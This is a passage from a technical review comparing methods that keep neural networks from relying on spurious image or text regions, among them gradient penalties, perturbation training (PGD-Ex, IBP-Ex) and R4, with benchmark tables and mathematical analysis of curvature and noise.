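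The theorem is more useful as an account of the mechanism than as a guarantee. The definition of C measures distance only along the region, but the proof requires the nearest covered input to have the same core. The bound on the slope also treats all training examples as contributing with the same sign, which is not true in general. Most importantly, C is a property of the finished model, so whether a given training method makes it small is an empirical question. Heo and colleagues warned in their conference slides that the search for the worst case quickly gets harder as the number of input dimensions grows.

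### The benchmark

Their main experiment compared the methods on four data sets. For the harder version of Decoy-MNIST, where the decoy fills half the image, they used a fully connected network with layers of 512 units. For Plant and ISIC they used four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. For the six classes of Salient-ImageNet they started from a ResNet-18, a common image network, already trained on ImageNet. They tuned each method's settings on validation data and ran the first three data sets with three random seeds.

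The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent. For Salient-ImageNet, the second number is relative core sensitivity on a scale up to 100.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Avg-Ex | PGD-Ex | IBP-Ex | PGD-Ex + penalty | IBP-Ex + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST | 15.1 / 10.5 | 72.5 / 46.2 | 29.5 / 19.5 | 67.6 / 51.4 | 68.1 / 47.6 | 96.9 / 95.8 | 96.9 / 95.0 |
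| Plant | 71.3 / 54.8 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 81.7 / 80.1 |
| ISIC | 77.3 / 55.9 | 76.4 / 60.2 | 77.1 / 55.2 | 78.7 / 64.4 | 75.1 / 64.2 | 79.6 / 67.5 | 78.4 / 65.2 |
| Salient-ImageNet | 96.4 / 47.9 | 88.3 / 52.5 | not reported | 93.8 / 58.7 | not reported | 94.6 / 65.0 | not reported |

Perturbation alone has its clearest advantage on Plant, where PGD-Ex beat the penalty by 10 points in the worst group and the standard deviations were 1.4 points or less. On Decoy-MNIST it led by 5 points, but its average accuracy was lower than the penalty's. On ISIC the difference was 4 points, but the penalty's results had a standard deviation of 7.4. On Salient-ImageNet the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by 8 points, and PGD-Ex lowered it by less than 3.

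On ISIC, the penalty, PGD-Ex and their combination all improved accuracy on benign lesions without a patch but reduced it on malignant ones, a trade-off that the averages don't show. Ordinary training classified 79.6% of malignant lesions correctly, compared with 63.2% for the penalty, 71.7% for PGD-Ex and 70.4% for the two together. Missing a cancer is the more dangerous error, so a model with higher worst-group accuracy is not necessarily better for diagnosis.

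Another test trained a small vision transformer, which relates parts of an image through attention, on Decoy-MNIST. Worst-group accuracy was 8.1% with ordinary training, 8.1% with a penalty on the network's attention to the decoy, and 37.4% with PGD-Ex. Worst-case training such as PGD-Ex doesn't require choosing an explanation method, which helps when the usual explanations for an architecture are unreliable.

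### Random noise did worse than the penalty

Avg-Ex had lower worst-group accuracy than the gradient penalty on all three data sets where Heo and colleagues tested both. The gap was 27 points on Decoy-MNIST, 4 on Plant and 5 on ISIC. The ISIC gap is well within the variation between runs, but the other two are larger than the standard deviations. Avg-Ex did help on Plant, raising worst-group accuracy by nearly 10 points over ordinary training. Heo and colleagues suggested that the spurious features in the Plant backgrounds are unstable enough for simple noise to destroy them.

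The case for perturbation therefore depends on PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex. A random draw makes some decoy pixels lighter and others darker, and the effects largely cancel in a model that adds up evidence from the whole decoy. PGD-Ex moves all the pixels in the direction that misleads the model most, so a far smaller change per pixel is enough to expose the model's reliance on the decoy.

Part of the gap may come from the settings. Heo and colleagues tried noise with σ between 0.03 and 2, and penalties with λ between 1 and 1,000. Under the squared-error formula λ = σ²/2, their strongest noise corresponds to a penalty with λ = 2, and keeping the clean loss alongside the noise weakens it further. The formula doesn't carry over exactly to cross-entropy, but they evidently tried much stronger settings for the penalty than for the noise. They also tuned weight decay, which penalizes large weights, for the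 gradient penalty, but for the other methods they kept the value chosen for ordinary training. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that noise would perform worse than an equally strong penalty.

Singla and colleagues found the opposite order. They trained ResNet-50 networks on their million-image version of Salient-ImageNet and measured accuracy with noise added outside the core. Averaged over four runs, accuracy was 52.0% with ordinary training, 54.4% with the gradient penalty and 59.2% with random noise. The noise result had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. This test, like relative core sensitivity, may also favour networks trained with noise. Those networks overfitted to the noise and lost accuracy on clean images. Leaving the noise out of randomly chosen batches, such as half of them, gave a better balance.

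### The combination

On Decoy-MNIST, the penalty alone reached 46.2% accuracy in the worst group and PGD-Ex alone reached 51.4%, but together they reached 95.8%. Neither method alone came close to this at any strength Heo and colleagues tried, which suggests that the two impose different constraints. If they imposed the same one, combining them would be equivalent to using a stronger setting of either. Drawing on measurements of the input gradient, Heo and colleagues argue that PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex leave some dependence on the decoy because it has so many pixels, while the penalty suppresses the response to the decoy but also weakens the response to the digit.

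PGD-Ex also improved when combined with a penalty that was ineffective by itself. This penalty, from Rieger and colleagues, applies to the region's contribution to the output, which is computed by splitting up the network's internal values instead of taking a gradient. Worst-group accuracy was 10.0% with the penalty alone and 64.2% with both methods, about 13 points higher than with PGD-Ex alone.

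Gains were smaller on the other data sets. On ISIC, adding the penalty to PGD-Ex raised worst-group accuracy by 3 points. On Plant, it lowered that accuracy from 78.5% to 76.7%, a difference within the variation between runs, although IBP-Ex gained 6 points there. On Salient-ImageNet, the combination scored 94.6% on clean images and 93.8% with noise in the irrelevant part, so the noise had little effect. In Singla and colleagues' experiments, noise and a penalty together scored 63.9%, nearly 5 points above noise alone.

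Ghitu and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later repeated part of the comparison. On a Decoy-MNIST with a small patch in one corner, the penalty scored 85.4% in the worst group, IBP-Ex 83.7% and the two together 88.1%. The large gain from combining them thus seems specific to the version with the half-image decoy. On Plant, the penalty scored 64.8%, IBP-Ex 72.4% and the combination 76.0%. The standard deviation was above 20 points for each method alone and 5 for the combination, so greater stability between runs may be one of the main benefits of combining them.

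The same follow-up found that weight decay accounted for much of these methods' performance. When Ghitu and colleagues reduced the share of training images with masks but kept the tuned weight decay, worst-group accuracy barely changed for the methods that relied on weight decay. A method that learned from the masks should have become less accurate. They suspected that general smoothing of the network was at least necessary for the earlier results, including those of the combined method. This weakens the argument that perturbing the region removes the need for smoothing.

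### Costs and limits

PGD-Ex is slow because it differentiates through the network at every step of the search. On ISIC, it took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training, and 7.0 times as long with the penalty added. IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as the penalty alone, and 3.5 times as long with the penalty added. PGD-Ex also needed 2.5 times as much memory as IBP-Ex.

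IBP-Ex takes less compute than PGD-Ex but is harder to use on large networks. Heo and colleagues recommended interval bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers, because the intervals can become too wide to be informative in deeper ones. They did not report IBP-Ex results for the ResNet-18 on Salient-ImageNet. PGD-Ex can be used on deeper networks, but its search isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Taking more than seven steps brought little improvement, and on ISIC a search with 25 steps made worst-group accuracy unstable.

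To test how much networks trained on ISIC still depended on the patches, Heo and colleagues took benign images with a patch and painted over the patch with its average colour, so that it resembled skin. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD-Ex, from 98.5% to 81.6% for IBP-Ex, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for IBP-Ex with the penalty. The standard deviations between runs were large, at 10 to 17 points, but all three networks still relied on the patch to classify lesions as benign. IBP-Ex may have done better because its bound covers every combination of pixel values in the box, while PGD-Ex trains on a single one.

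The ISIC masks limit all of these methods because they cover only the benign images with a patch. Training therefore alters patches on benign lesions and leaves the malignant images unchanged. The model learns that a benign lesion stays benign when its patch changes, and it must generalize from that to malignant lesions with a patch. Placing artificial patches on malignant images would address this, but that is region replacement, which needs a rule for creating realistic patches.

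Finally, the user has to choose σ or κ. Heo and colleagues tried boxes with κ from 0.03 to 5 for PGD-Ex and from 0.01 to 2 for IBP-Ex. For IBP-Ex, they usually took the largest value at which training still converged. Koistinen and Holmstrom had already warned against choosing the amount of noise blindly and recommended cross-validation, which compares settings on examples left out of training. In their four-dimensional classification problem with 44 training examples, noise chosen this way reduced the error rate from 28.1% to 18.9%.

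When the validation data contain the shortcut, cross-validation is as unreliable for choosing σ and κ as it is for λ, because a range too narrow to remove the shortcut looks adequate. Heo and colleagues could avoid this problem on Decoy-MNIST because their validation images had misleading decoys. Someone with only the original ISIC photographs would have to set the range from knowledge of how much the patches vary.

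## The case for penalizing the gradient across the region's whole range

The gradient penalty fails when a model's output is flat at the training examples but changes between them. Perturbation methods address this by changing the data instead of penalizing the gradient. A third approach still penalizes the gradient, but also does so at other values of the spurious region, with the core held fixed. Ghitu and colleagues developed the most complete version of this idea by adapting the search from PGD-Ex and the intervals from IBP-Ex.

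Penalizing the gradient can still correct a model that is already confident and right, even though its loss hardly changes with the region. If adding a patch raises the gap between two logits from 5 to 9, the gradient of that gap integrates to 4 along the path from the input without the patch to the input with it.

### Flat along the whole path

For a fixed core, the outputs for two region values s and s′ differ by the integral of the gradient along the straight path between them. If the gradient on the region is zero everywhere on the path, the output does not change. If it is zero for every value the region's pixels can take, the output for that core does not depend on the region. This holds for changes of any size and involves no Taylor expansion.

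Training usually makes the gradient small instead of exactly zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality covers that case:

(f(c, s′) − f(c, s))² ≤ ‖s′ − s‖² ∫₀¹ ‖∇ₛf(c, s + t(s′ − s))‖² dt.

The integral on the right is a gradient penalty averaged over the path. In the running example, suppose a model's output rises from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1. Its average squared slope over that interval is at least 1, even if the model is flat at both ends and therefore steeper in the middle. A penalty applied only at the two ends would be zero for such a model.

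The condition is stricter than necessary. To ignore a plaster, a model only has to give the same output for an image with the plaster and the same image with bare skin in its place. The images on the straight line between those two show half-transparent plasters, which never appear in real photographs, but the penalty pushes the gradient toward zero there too.

### Averaging over noise

Training cannot check every path, so it has to sample region values, and Gaussian noise is a convenient way to do so. Under this noise, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of a function's output by the average of its squared gradient norm. *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) states it as Var f(X) ≤ E‖∇f(X)‖² for independent standard Gaussian variables X₁, …, Xₙ and any continuously differentiable f. The inequality doesn't weaken as n, the number of pixels, grows.

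For a shortcut, only the region should vary. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) contains a conditional version in which one direction varies and the others stay fixed. The proof applies the ordinary inequality with the fixed part held constant, then averages over the fixed part. The same argument works for a region with many pixels, and rescaling the noise to standard deviation σ gives

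Var f(c, s + ε) ≤ σ² E‖∇ₛf(c, s + ε)‖².

The right side averages the squared gradient over the noise, and the gradient at s alone cannot replace that average. For example, f = s² has zero gradient at s = 0, so a bound based only on the gradient there would be zero. The output under noise is ε², which has variance 2σ⁴. The averaged squared gradient is 4σ², so the right side is 4σ⁴ and the inequality holds.

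This connects the gradient to region noise without requiring the noise to be small. With squared error, the noisy loss splits exactly into two parts:

E[(f(c, s + ε) − y)²] = (E f(c, s + ε) − y)² + Var f(c, s + ε).

The second part is the loss added by depending on the region, and the averaged gradient penalty bounds it for every σ. Bishop's derivation gives an approximate equality instead of a bound, but only for small σ.

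The reverse does not hold, because a function can have a small variance and a large averaged gradient. A ripple such as f = 0.001 sin(1000s) changes the output by at most 0.002, yet its slope reaches 1. A gradient penalty would therefore penalize this ripple heavily, whereas region noise would hardly penalize it.

A small variance also allows rare, large changes. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) contrasts the Poincaré inequality with Gaussian concentration, a stronger result for functions whose gradient never exceeds L. For these functions, the probability that the output differs from its mean by more than t is at most 2 exp(−t²/(2L²σ²)). Suppose L = 0.1 and σ = 1. The variance bound alone allows the output to differ from its mean by more than 0.5 in up to 4% of draws, but the concentration bound puts the probability below one in 100,000. Limiting the largest gradient therefore gives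 a stronger guarantee than limiting the average, though it is harder to do.

### Noise inside the penalty

The averaged penalty is simple to implement. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, computed the ordinary loss on the clean input and the gradient penalty on a noisy copy. They applied it to the whole input. For a region, the objective would be

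Σᵢ ℓ(f(cᵢ, sᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σᵢ E‖∇ₛf(cᵢ, sᵢ + ε)‖².

To see what this penalizes, expand the gradient around s and average the square over the noise:

E‖∇ₛf(c, s + ε)‖² = ‖∇ₛf‖² + σ²[‖Hₛₛ‖² + ∇ₛf·∇ₛ(tr Hₛₛ)] + O(σ⁴).

Here ‖Hₛₛ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian on the region. The other term in the square brackets contains third derivatives and vanishes wherever the gradient is zero. At such points, adding noise inside the penalty therefore penalizes both positive and negative curvature. The weight on the squared Hessian is λσ² (Rifai and colleagues mistakenly printed 2λσ²).

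Ordinary noise on the data penalizes the squared Hessian only at order σ⁴, and its curvature term at order σ² can be negative. With the noise inside the penalty, λ and σ are separate settings, so the user can adjust the penalty on curvature without changing the weight on the slope. For λ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the weight on the squared Hessian is 0.01, compared with on the order of 0.0001 for noise on the data.

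In the running example, the function f = 3s² − 2s³ rises from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1 and is level at both ends, so the plain penalty on it is zero. When noise with σ = 0.1 is added to s inside the penalty, the average squared slope around each end is 0.37. But this only works if the noise reaches the values of s where the output rises. A model that stayed flat until s = 0.4 would incur almost no penalty, because noise starting from s = 0 gets that far only about once in 30,000 draws.

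Rifai and colleagues described an extreme case of the same weakness in the plain penalty, an infinitely narrow spike whose slope is zero at the tip and infinite right beside it. Smooth networks cannot produce such a spike, but a network with enough capacity could come close.

Their experiments used handwritten digits without any shortcut. On MNIST, the test error was 1.82% with ordinary training, 1.33% with noise on the input, 1.31% with a gradient penalty and 1.19% with both. The difference between the last two is 12 of the 10,000 test images. On USPS, a smaller set of digits, the error fell from 4.85% with either method alone to 4.6% with both, a difference of five images. These gains are too small to establish much, and they concern ordinary accuracy, not reliance on a region.

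### The largest gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum. Their method, R4 (short for "robustly right for the right reasons"), minimizes

Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(cᵢ, sᵢ), yᵢ) + λ max ‖∇ₛf(cᵢ, sᵢ + ξ)‖ ], with the maximum over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ϵ.

The method penalizes the steepest slope within a distance ϵ of the training example when only the region changes. Finding this slope exactly is intractable even for fully connected networks, so the paper offers three approximations.

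Rand-R4 draws random values of the region near the training example, computes the gradient at each and keeps the worst. It can miss the steepest point, particularly when the region has many pixels. Adv-R4 searches by projected gradient descent, as PGD-Ex does, but for a point that changes the gradient rather than one that raises the loss. It can stop at a local maximum, so it also tends to underestimate the worst case.

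Cert-R4 computes an upper limit by sending intervals through the network in both directions. The forward pass is the same as in IBP-Ex. A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 if its input range is entirely positive, 0 if the range is entirely negative, and anything from 0 to 1 if the range includes zero. The backward pass multiplies these slopes by the weights to get an interval for the derivative with respect to each pixel. The true gradient always lies inside the intervals, but they can be far too wide.

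Cert-R4 also takes the least computation of the three. According to the running times Ghitu and colleagues give, it takes two forward and backward passes per example, while Rand-R4 takes one per draw and Adv-R4 takes two per search step. But the intervals become too loose for large networks, so the paper has no Cert-R4 results for ResNet-18 or the language model BERT.

The formulas for all three versions differ from the objective in one important way. They measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training example, not how large it is. The model f(c, s) = s has a gradient of 1 everywhere, so its gradient never moves and the formulas assign it no penalty, even though it depends entirely on the shortcut. The original objective would penalize it. Adding the plain penalty would close the gap, since

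‖∇ₛf(c, s + ξ)‖ ≤ ‖∇ₛf(c, s)‖ + ‖∇ₛf(c, s + ξ) − ∇ₛf(c, s)‖.

Ghitu and colleagues describe their aim as reducing both quantities together, but the three formulas contain only the change.

### Checking the bound

The theoretical argument for R4 is a limit on how far the output can move. Suppose the gradient on the region is at most δ* everywhere within ϵ of a training example. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that a change in the region within that distance moves the output by at most

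δ*ϵ(1 + ϵ/2).

They start from a Taylor expansion, whose first-order term is at most δ*ϵ. To bound the remainder, they also bound the Hessian by δ*, arguing that a bound on the gradient implies the same bound on the Hessian.

That step is false, as the ripple f(s) = (δ*/k) sin(ks) shows. Its slope never exceeds δ*, but its second derivative reaches δ*k, which grows without limit as k increases. With δ* = 0.1 and k = 1,000, the second derivative reaches 100, while the output changes by no more than 0.0002.

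The conclusion survives because the proof does not need the Hessian. By the mean value theorem, the output moves by at most the largest slope times the distance:

|f(c, s + ξ) − f(c, s)| ≤ δ*‖ξ‖ ≤ δ*ϵ.

This bound is tighter than the published one, and the path integral extends it to ReLU networks. It also removes one of the paper's arguments against combining IBP-Ex with a gradient penalty. Ghitu and colleagues say the combination neglects the extra term δ*ϵ²/2, but this term comes from the faulty step and does not describe any real change in the output.

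Their comparison for linear models has a similar problem. They limit how far the output can move and derive a limit on the region's weights that grows with √k, where k is the number of irrelevant inputs, whereas R4 limits the weights directly. The factor √k appears because they change one input at a time. If the change can go in any direction within a radius ϵ, the output can move by up to ϵ‖w_S‖. Limiting this movement to τ then keeps ‖w_S‖ to at most τ/ϵ for any number of inputs, so for a linear model, limiting the worst change in output is the same constraint as limiting the gradient.

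The guarantee holds if δ* is a true maximum, which only Cert-R4 can certify, and ϵ is at least as large as the changes that will occur in use. In the running example, a ball around s = 0 must have a radius of at least 1 to include s = 1.

### Results on six data sets

Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on versions of four data sets that Heo and colleagues had used, and on two new ones. Decoy-DERM consists of skin images with a coloured patch in one corner that matches the label during training. Decoy-IMDB consists of film reviews, and every positive training review begins with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while test reviews contain one of the two words at random. Words have no intermediate values, so here R4 swaps the spurious words for others and penalizes the gradient with respect to their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

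The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent. For Salient-ImageNet, the second number is relative core sensitivity.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Smooth-R3 | IBP-Ex + penalty | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST | 63.9 / 22.4 | 92.2 / 85.4 | 93.3 / 85.3 | 93.1 / 88.1 | 93.3 / 88.9 | 93.5 / 89.5 | 97.0 / 94.7 |
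| Decoy-DERM | 50.3 / 48.4 | 68.4 / 68.3 | 71.0 / 70.8 | 70.2 / 70.1 | 71.1 / 69.5 | 72.3 / 70.5 | 78.2 / 78.1 |
| Decoy-IMDB | 50.0 / 0.1 | 71.4 / 64.7 | 74.0 / 68.6 | not reported | 78.2 / 74.0 | 86.8 / 83.0 | not reported |
| ISIC | 82.0 / 51.7 | 72.5 / 63.0 | 86.2 / 64.6 | 83.3 / 70.9 | 87.3 / 78.2 | 85.7 / 66.7 | 85.4 / 71.5 |
| Plant | 70.8 / 52.5 | 74.5 / 64.8 | 69.8 / 61.9 | 76.5 / 76.0 | 67.2 / 66.5 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 82.7 / 82.3 |
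| Salient-ImageNet | 99.1 / 48.5 | 95.5 / 51.6 | 96.4 / 53.4 | not reported | 98.2 / 62.4 | 99.1 / 68.5 | not reported |

Some version of R4 had the best worst-group accuracy or core sensitivity on every data set. The most informative comparison is between Cert-R4 and IBP-Ex alone, because both use intervals, Cert-R4 to bound the gradient and IBP-Ex to bound the output. Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy was 11 points higher on both decoy image sets and 10 points higher on Plant, but only 2 points higher on ISIC. This supports the view that the gradient is a good quantity to control, provided it is controlled beyond the training example.

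The results are less consistent for the other versions. Rand-R4 was the best method on ISIC, although it is the loosest approximation. On Plant, its average accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training, and its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points. On Decoy-IMDB, the standard deviations were 12 points for Adv-R4 and 20 for the plain penalty, so the 18-point lead is uncertain.

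Cert-R4 did not need weight decay on Decoy-MNIST. Its accuracy held up as Ghitu and colleagues removed masks from the training set and collapsed only when none were left, so the masks were clearly responsible for its accuracy. That is not true of the earlier methods, which depended heavily on weight decay. But Cert-R4 was sensitive to network size, and its accuracy dropped quickly when they added or removed layers without retuning it. Masks that were too large also harmed it because they covered part of the core, while masks that were too small did little damage.

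### Why averaging the gradient first is not enough

Smooth-R3 averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, a technique known as SmoothGrad, and penalizes that average instead of the gradient at the training example. Its worst-group accuracy was the same as the plain penalty's on Decoy-MNIST and 3 points lower on Plant, even though it looks like a way to penalize the gradient across the region's whole range with little compute.

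The order of the operations may explain this. Smooth-R3 averages the gradient and then squares it, so slopes in opposite directions cancel. The Poincaré inequality needs the gradient squared first and averaged afterwards. With noise on the region, the two quantities differ by

E‖∇ₛf(c, s + ε)‖² − ‖E ∇ₛf(c, s + ε)‖² = σ²‖Hₛₛ‖² + O(σ⁴),

so averaging first removes the squared-curvature term that makes Rifai and colleagues' penalty useful. For f = s² at s = 0, the averaged gradient is zero at every noise level, and Smooth-R3 would leave the function alone.

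The averaged gradient equals the gradient of a blurred copy of the model. Smooth-R3 therefore applies the plain penalty to the blurred copy and has the same weakness, because that copy can be flat at a training example and still rise elsewhere.

### Gradient fragility

Ghitu and colleagues also measured how much the gradient on the region could change when the region changes. Their measure, gradient fragility, is the average width of the certified intervals for the gradient, so a lower value means a steadier gradient.

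| Data set | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Smooth-R3 | IBP-Ex + penalty | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST | 497 | 4.35 | 4.33 | 3.43 | 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.93 |
| Decoy-DERM | 6,742 | 5,763 | 3,906 | 2,892 | 3,790 | 3,505 | 1.30 |
| ISIC | 0.42 | 0.002 | 1.03 | 2.88 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Plant | 4,011 | 4,520 | 2,082 | 1,105 | 1,286 | 1,788 | 89 |

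On Decoy-MNIST, fragility falls as worst-group accuracy rises, which fits the theory. The plain penalty cut fragility from 497 to 4.35, even though it acts directly only at the training examples. Weight decay probably helped. Smooth-R3 was no steadier than the plain penalty.

ISIC shows the opposite pattern. The plain penalty had by far the lowest fragility and the lowest worst-group accuracy of any method except ordinary training. Its fragility on the core was also 0.002, so the network had become almost insensitive to the whole image. A steady gradient on the region is a good sign only if the model still responds to the core. Cert-R4 still did on Decoy-MNIST, where its fragility was 39 on the core and 0.93 on the region.

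The values in the thousands are harder to interpret. They come from deeper convolutional networks, where the intervals may be wide because they are computed imprecisely, not because the gradient changes that much. Cert-R4 trains on the same kind of interval, so it would score well on this measure even if its true gradients were no steadier than the other methods'.

### Two scores for the plain penalty on Decoy-MNIST

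The plain gradient penalty averaged 92.2% on Decoy-MNIST in this study by Ghitu and colleagues, who used the small corner patch, but 72.5% in the earlier study by Heo and colleagues, who used the half-image decoy. The half-image version was much harder to begin with, since ordinary training scored 15.1% on it and 63.9% on the patch version.

The networks also differed. Ghitu and colleagues used one hidden layer of 512 units and greyscale images, while Heo and colleagues used three hidden layers of 512 units and colour images. (Their appendix lists this network under ISIC, but its ten outputs only make sense for digits.) Depth probably contributed to the gap. When Ghitu and colleagues varied the number of layers on the easier version, Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 beat the plain penalty and IBP-Ex by up to 40 points in the worst group, for instance at three layers.

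The 72.5% figure is uncertain. In a separate table of settings, Heo and colleagues list six values of λ for the penalty, and the best average accuracy is 64.1%, with 28.1% in the worst group. Both numbers and their standard deviations match the main table's entry for a different method, so one of the entries may be a copying error. The difference in weight decay could also explain why the table of settings never reaches 72.5%. Neither paper tried both data sets with both networks, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point gap comes from the data and how much from the architecture.

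### Penalties on integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is an attribution method that already uses a path, which makes it a natural candidate for this approach. It compares an input x with a baseline x′, often a black image, and gives each pixel i the score

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) explains that integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to a pixel along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The scores of all pixels sum to f(x) − f(x′).

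Heo and colleagues tested a penalty on these scores on their half-image Decoy-MNIST. It reached an average accuracy of 26.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 17.6%, both far below the plain penalty. Combining it with PGD-Ex raised these to 80.5% and 62.1%, still much worse than PGD-Ex with the plain penalty. They did not explain the weak result or state which baseline they used, so any explanation is partly a guess.

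The most likely problem is that the penalty followed the wrong path. With a black baseline, the path runs through darker and darker copies of the whole image, so the core fades with the region. The argument for controlling the gradient along a path holds only if the core stays fixed while the region changes. A model can satisfy the penalty on the faded images and still respond to a new decoy beside a digit at full brightness.

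In some networks, the gradients along this path add almost no information to the gradient at the training example. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) studied networks without bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. In a ReLU network without these terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the gradient is constant along the line from black to the image. The integrated-gradient score is then the pixel's value times its gradient at the training example. Heo and colleagues' network had bias terms, so this does not apply exactly, but the result shows that a long path can still contain no new information about the region.

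Even if the path stayed within the region, the score could miss some of the model's dependence on it. The score adds up signed slopes, so a rise and a later fall cancel out, and a total of zero shows only that the model's output is the same at both ends of the path. The factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) also gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline. In the running example with a baseline of s = 0, every example with s = 0 gets a score of zero under any model, including f(c, s) = s, so only the examples with s = 1 constrain the model.

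Using many baselines should help with this. Expected gradients, a later method, averages over baselines sampled from a set of reference inputs. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), penalizing expected gradients worked substantially better than penalizing plain gradients. Heo and colleagues found the reverse for integrated gradients, though the two papers used different tasks and baselines.

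Optimization is another possible cause. Hesse and colleagues note that accurate attributions had made training slow, while those that were quicker to compute had made the penalties ineffective. In *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), which also trained on integrated gradients, gradient descent became very unstable as networks grew deeper. Heo and colleagues' network had only three hidden layers, so instability is a less convincing explanation than the choice of path.

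More recent evidence suggests that integrated gradients would also be a poor way to check whether a penalty has worked. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts such as a coloured square or a tint over the whole image. They penalized plain gradients at the training examples. The integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps then shifted towards the clothing along with the plain gradient maps, but methods that cover or replace parts of the image showed a weaker and less consistent shift. The penalty raised average accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points, while training on images of the clothing alone raised it by up to 4.8 points.

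## How large perturbations bring in curvature and higher-order terms

The gradient penalty can replace region noise only when the slope stays nearly constant over the distance the noise covers. If the slope changes faster than that, the penalty can be too weak or too strong. Both errors can be shown with a single region value.

### The fourth-order term

Hold the core fixed and write the output as a function f(s) of one region value. Under Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ,

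f(s + ε) = f + f′ε + ½f″ε² + ⅙f‴ε³ + …

The variance of this output measures how strongly the model responds to the noise. The linear term contributes σ²f′². The quadratic term contributes ½σ⁴f″², because the variance of ε² is 2σ⁴. The linear and cubic terms also rise and fall together, which adds σ⁴f′f‴ since the average of ε⁴ is 3σ⁴. The result is

Var f(s + ε) = σ²f′² + σ⁴(½f″² + f′f‴) + O(σ⁶).

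The gradient penalty includes only the first term. Ignoring the third derivative, the curvature term is as large as the gradient term once σ reaches √2·|f′/f″|. If the slope and the second derivative are both 1, the two terms are equal at σ ≈ 1.4. If training cuts the slope to 0.1 without changing the second derivative, they are equal at σ ≈ 0.14. So the more the penalty reduces the slope at a training point without reducing the second derivative, the smaller the noise must be for the penalty to replace it there.

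The squared error also includes a shift in the average output, which moves by ½σ²f″. If the model fits the label exactly without noise, so that f(s) = y, then

E[(f(s + ε) − y)²] = σ²f′² + σ⁴(¾f″² + f′f‴) + O(σ⁶).

At a point where f′ = 0, the gradient penalty is zero but the noisy error is ¾σ⁴f″². This term differs from the one Bishop dropped, which multiplies the curvature by the residual and is zero when the fit is exact. Rifai and colleagues also derived the fourth-order term, but with a coefficient of ¼ because they took the average of ε⁴ to be σ⁴ instead of 3σ⁴.

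When the region has several pixels, ¾f″² becomes ¼[2‖Hₛₛ‖² + (tr Hₛₛ)²]. If 100 pixels have the same second derivative and do not interact, the (tr Hₛₛ)² term is 50 times the 2‖Hₛₛ‖² term, so a little curvature in each of many pixels can add up to a large error.

In the running example, the function f = 3s² − 2s³ rises from 0 to 1 and has zero slope at both ends. Its exact error under noise around s = 0 is 27σ⁴ + 60σ⁶, which is 0.0028 at σ = 0.1. Noise therefore adds some loss where the gradient penalty adds none, but too little to discourage the shortcut much.

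### A sine and a cosine

For waves, the variance has an exact formula at every noise level. Let ω be the frequency, and add noise around s = 0. The function cos(ωs) is at the top of a wave there, so its slope is zero, and

Var cos(ωε) = ½(1 − e^(−ω²σ²))².

The function sin(ωs) is at its steepest at s = 0, with slope ω, and

Var sin(ωε) = ½(1 − e^(−2ω²σ²)).

The first-order prediction is σ²f′², which is 0 for the cosine and ω²σ² for the sine.

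| ωσ | Sine, first-order | Sine, exact | Cosine, first-order | Cosine, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The prediction is good up to about ωσ = 0.3. At ωσ = 3, noise within one standard deviation covers almost a full wave, and the starting point on the wave no longer matters. Both functions then have a variance of about 0.5, while the penalty is 9 for one and 0 for the other. Changing λ cannot correct this because λ multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

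Adding the next term does not help at this noise level. For the sine, the prediction becomes ω²σ² − ω⁴σ⁴, which is −72 at ωσ = 3, even though a variance cannot be negative. For the cosine, the prediction becomes 40.5, while the true variance is about 0.5. The full series converges for both functions, but for the sine its terms grow to about three million before they shrink.

The overestimate is especially large for a tiny, fast ripple such as f = 0.001 sin(1000s). At σ = 0.1, the first-order prediction of the variance is 0.01, but the exact value is 0.0000005. The straight line f = s has the same slope at s = 0, so it gets the same penalty there, even though its output changes by 1 between s = 0 and s = 1.

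### Finite noise as smoothing

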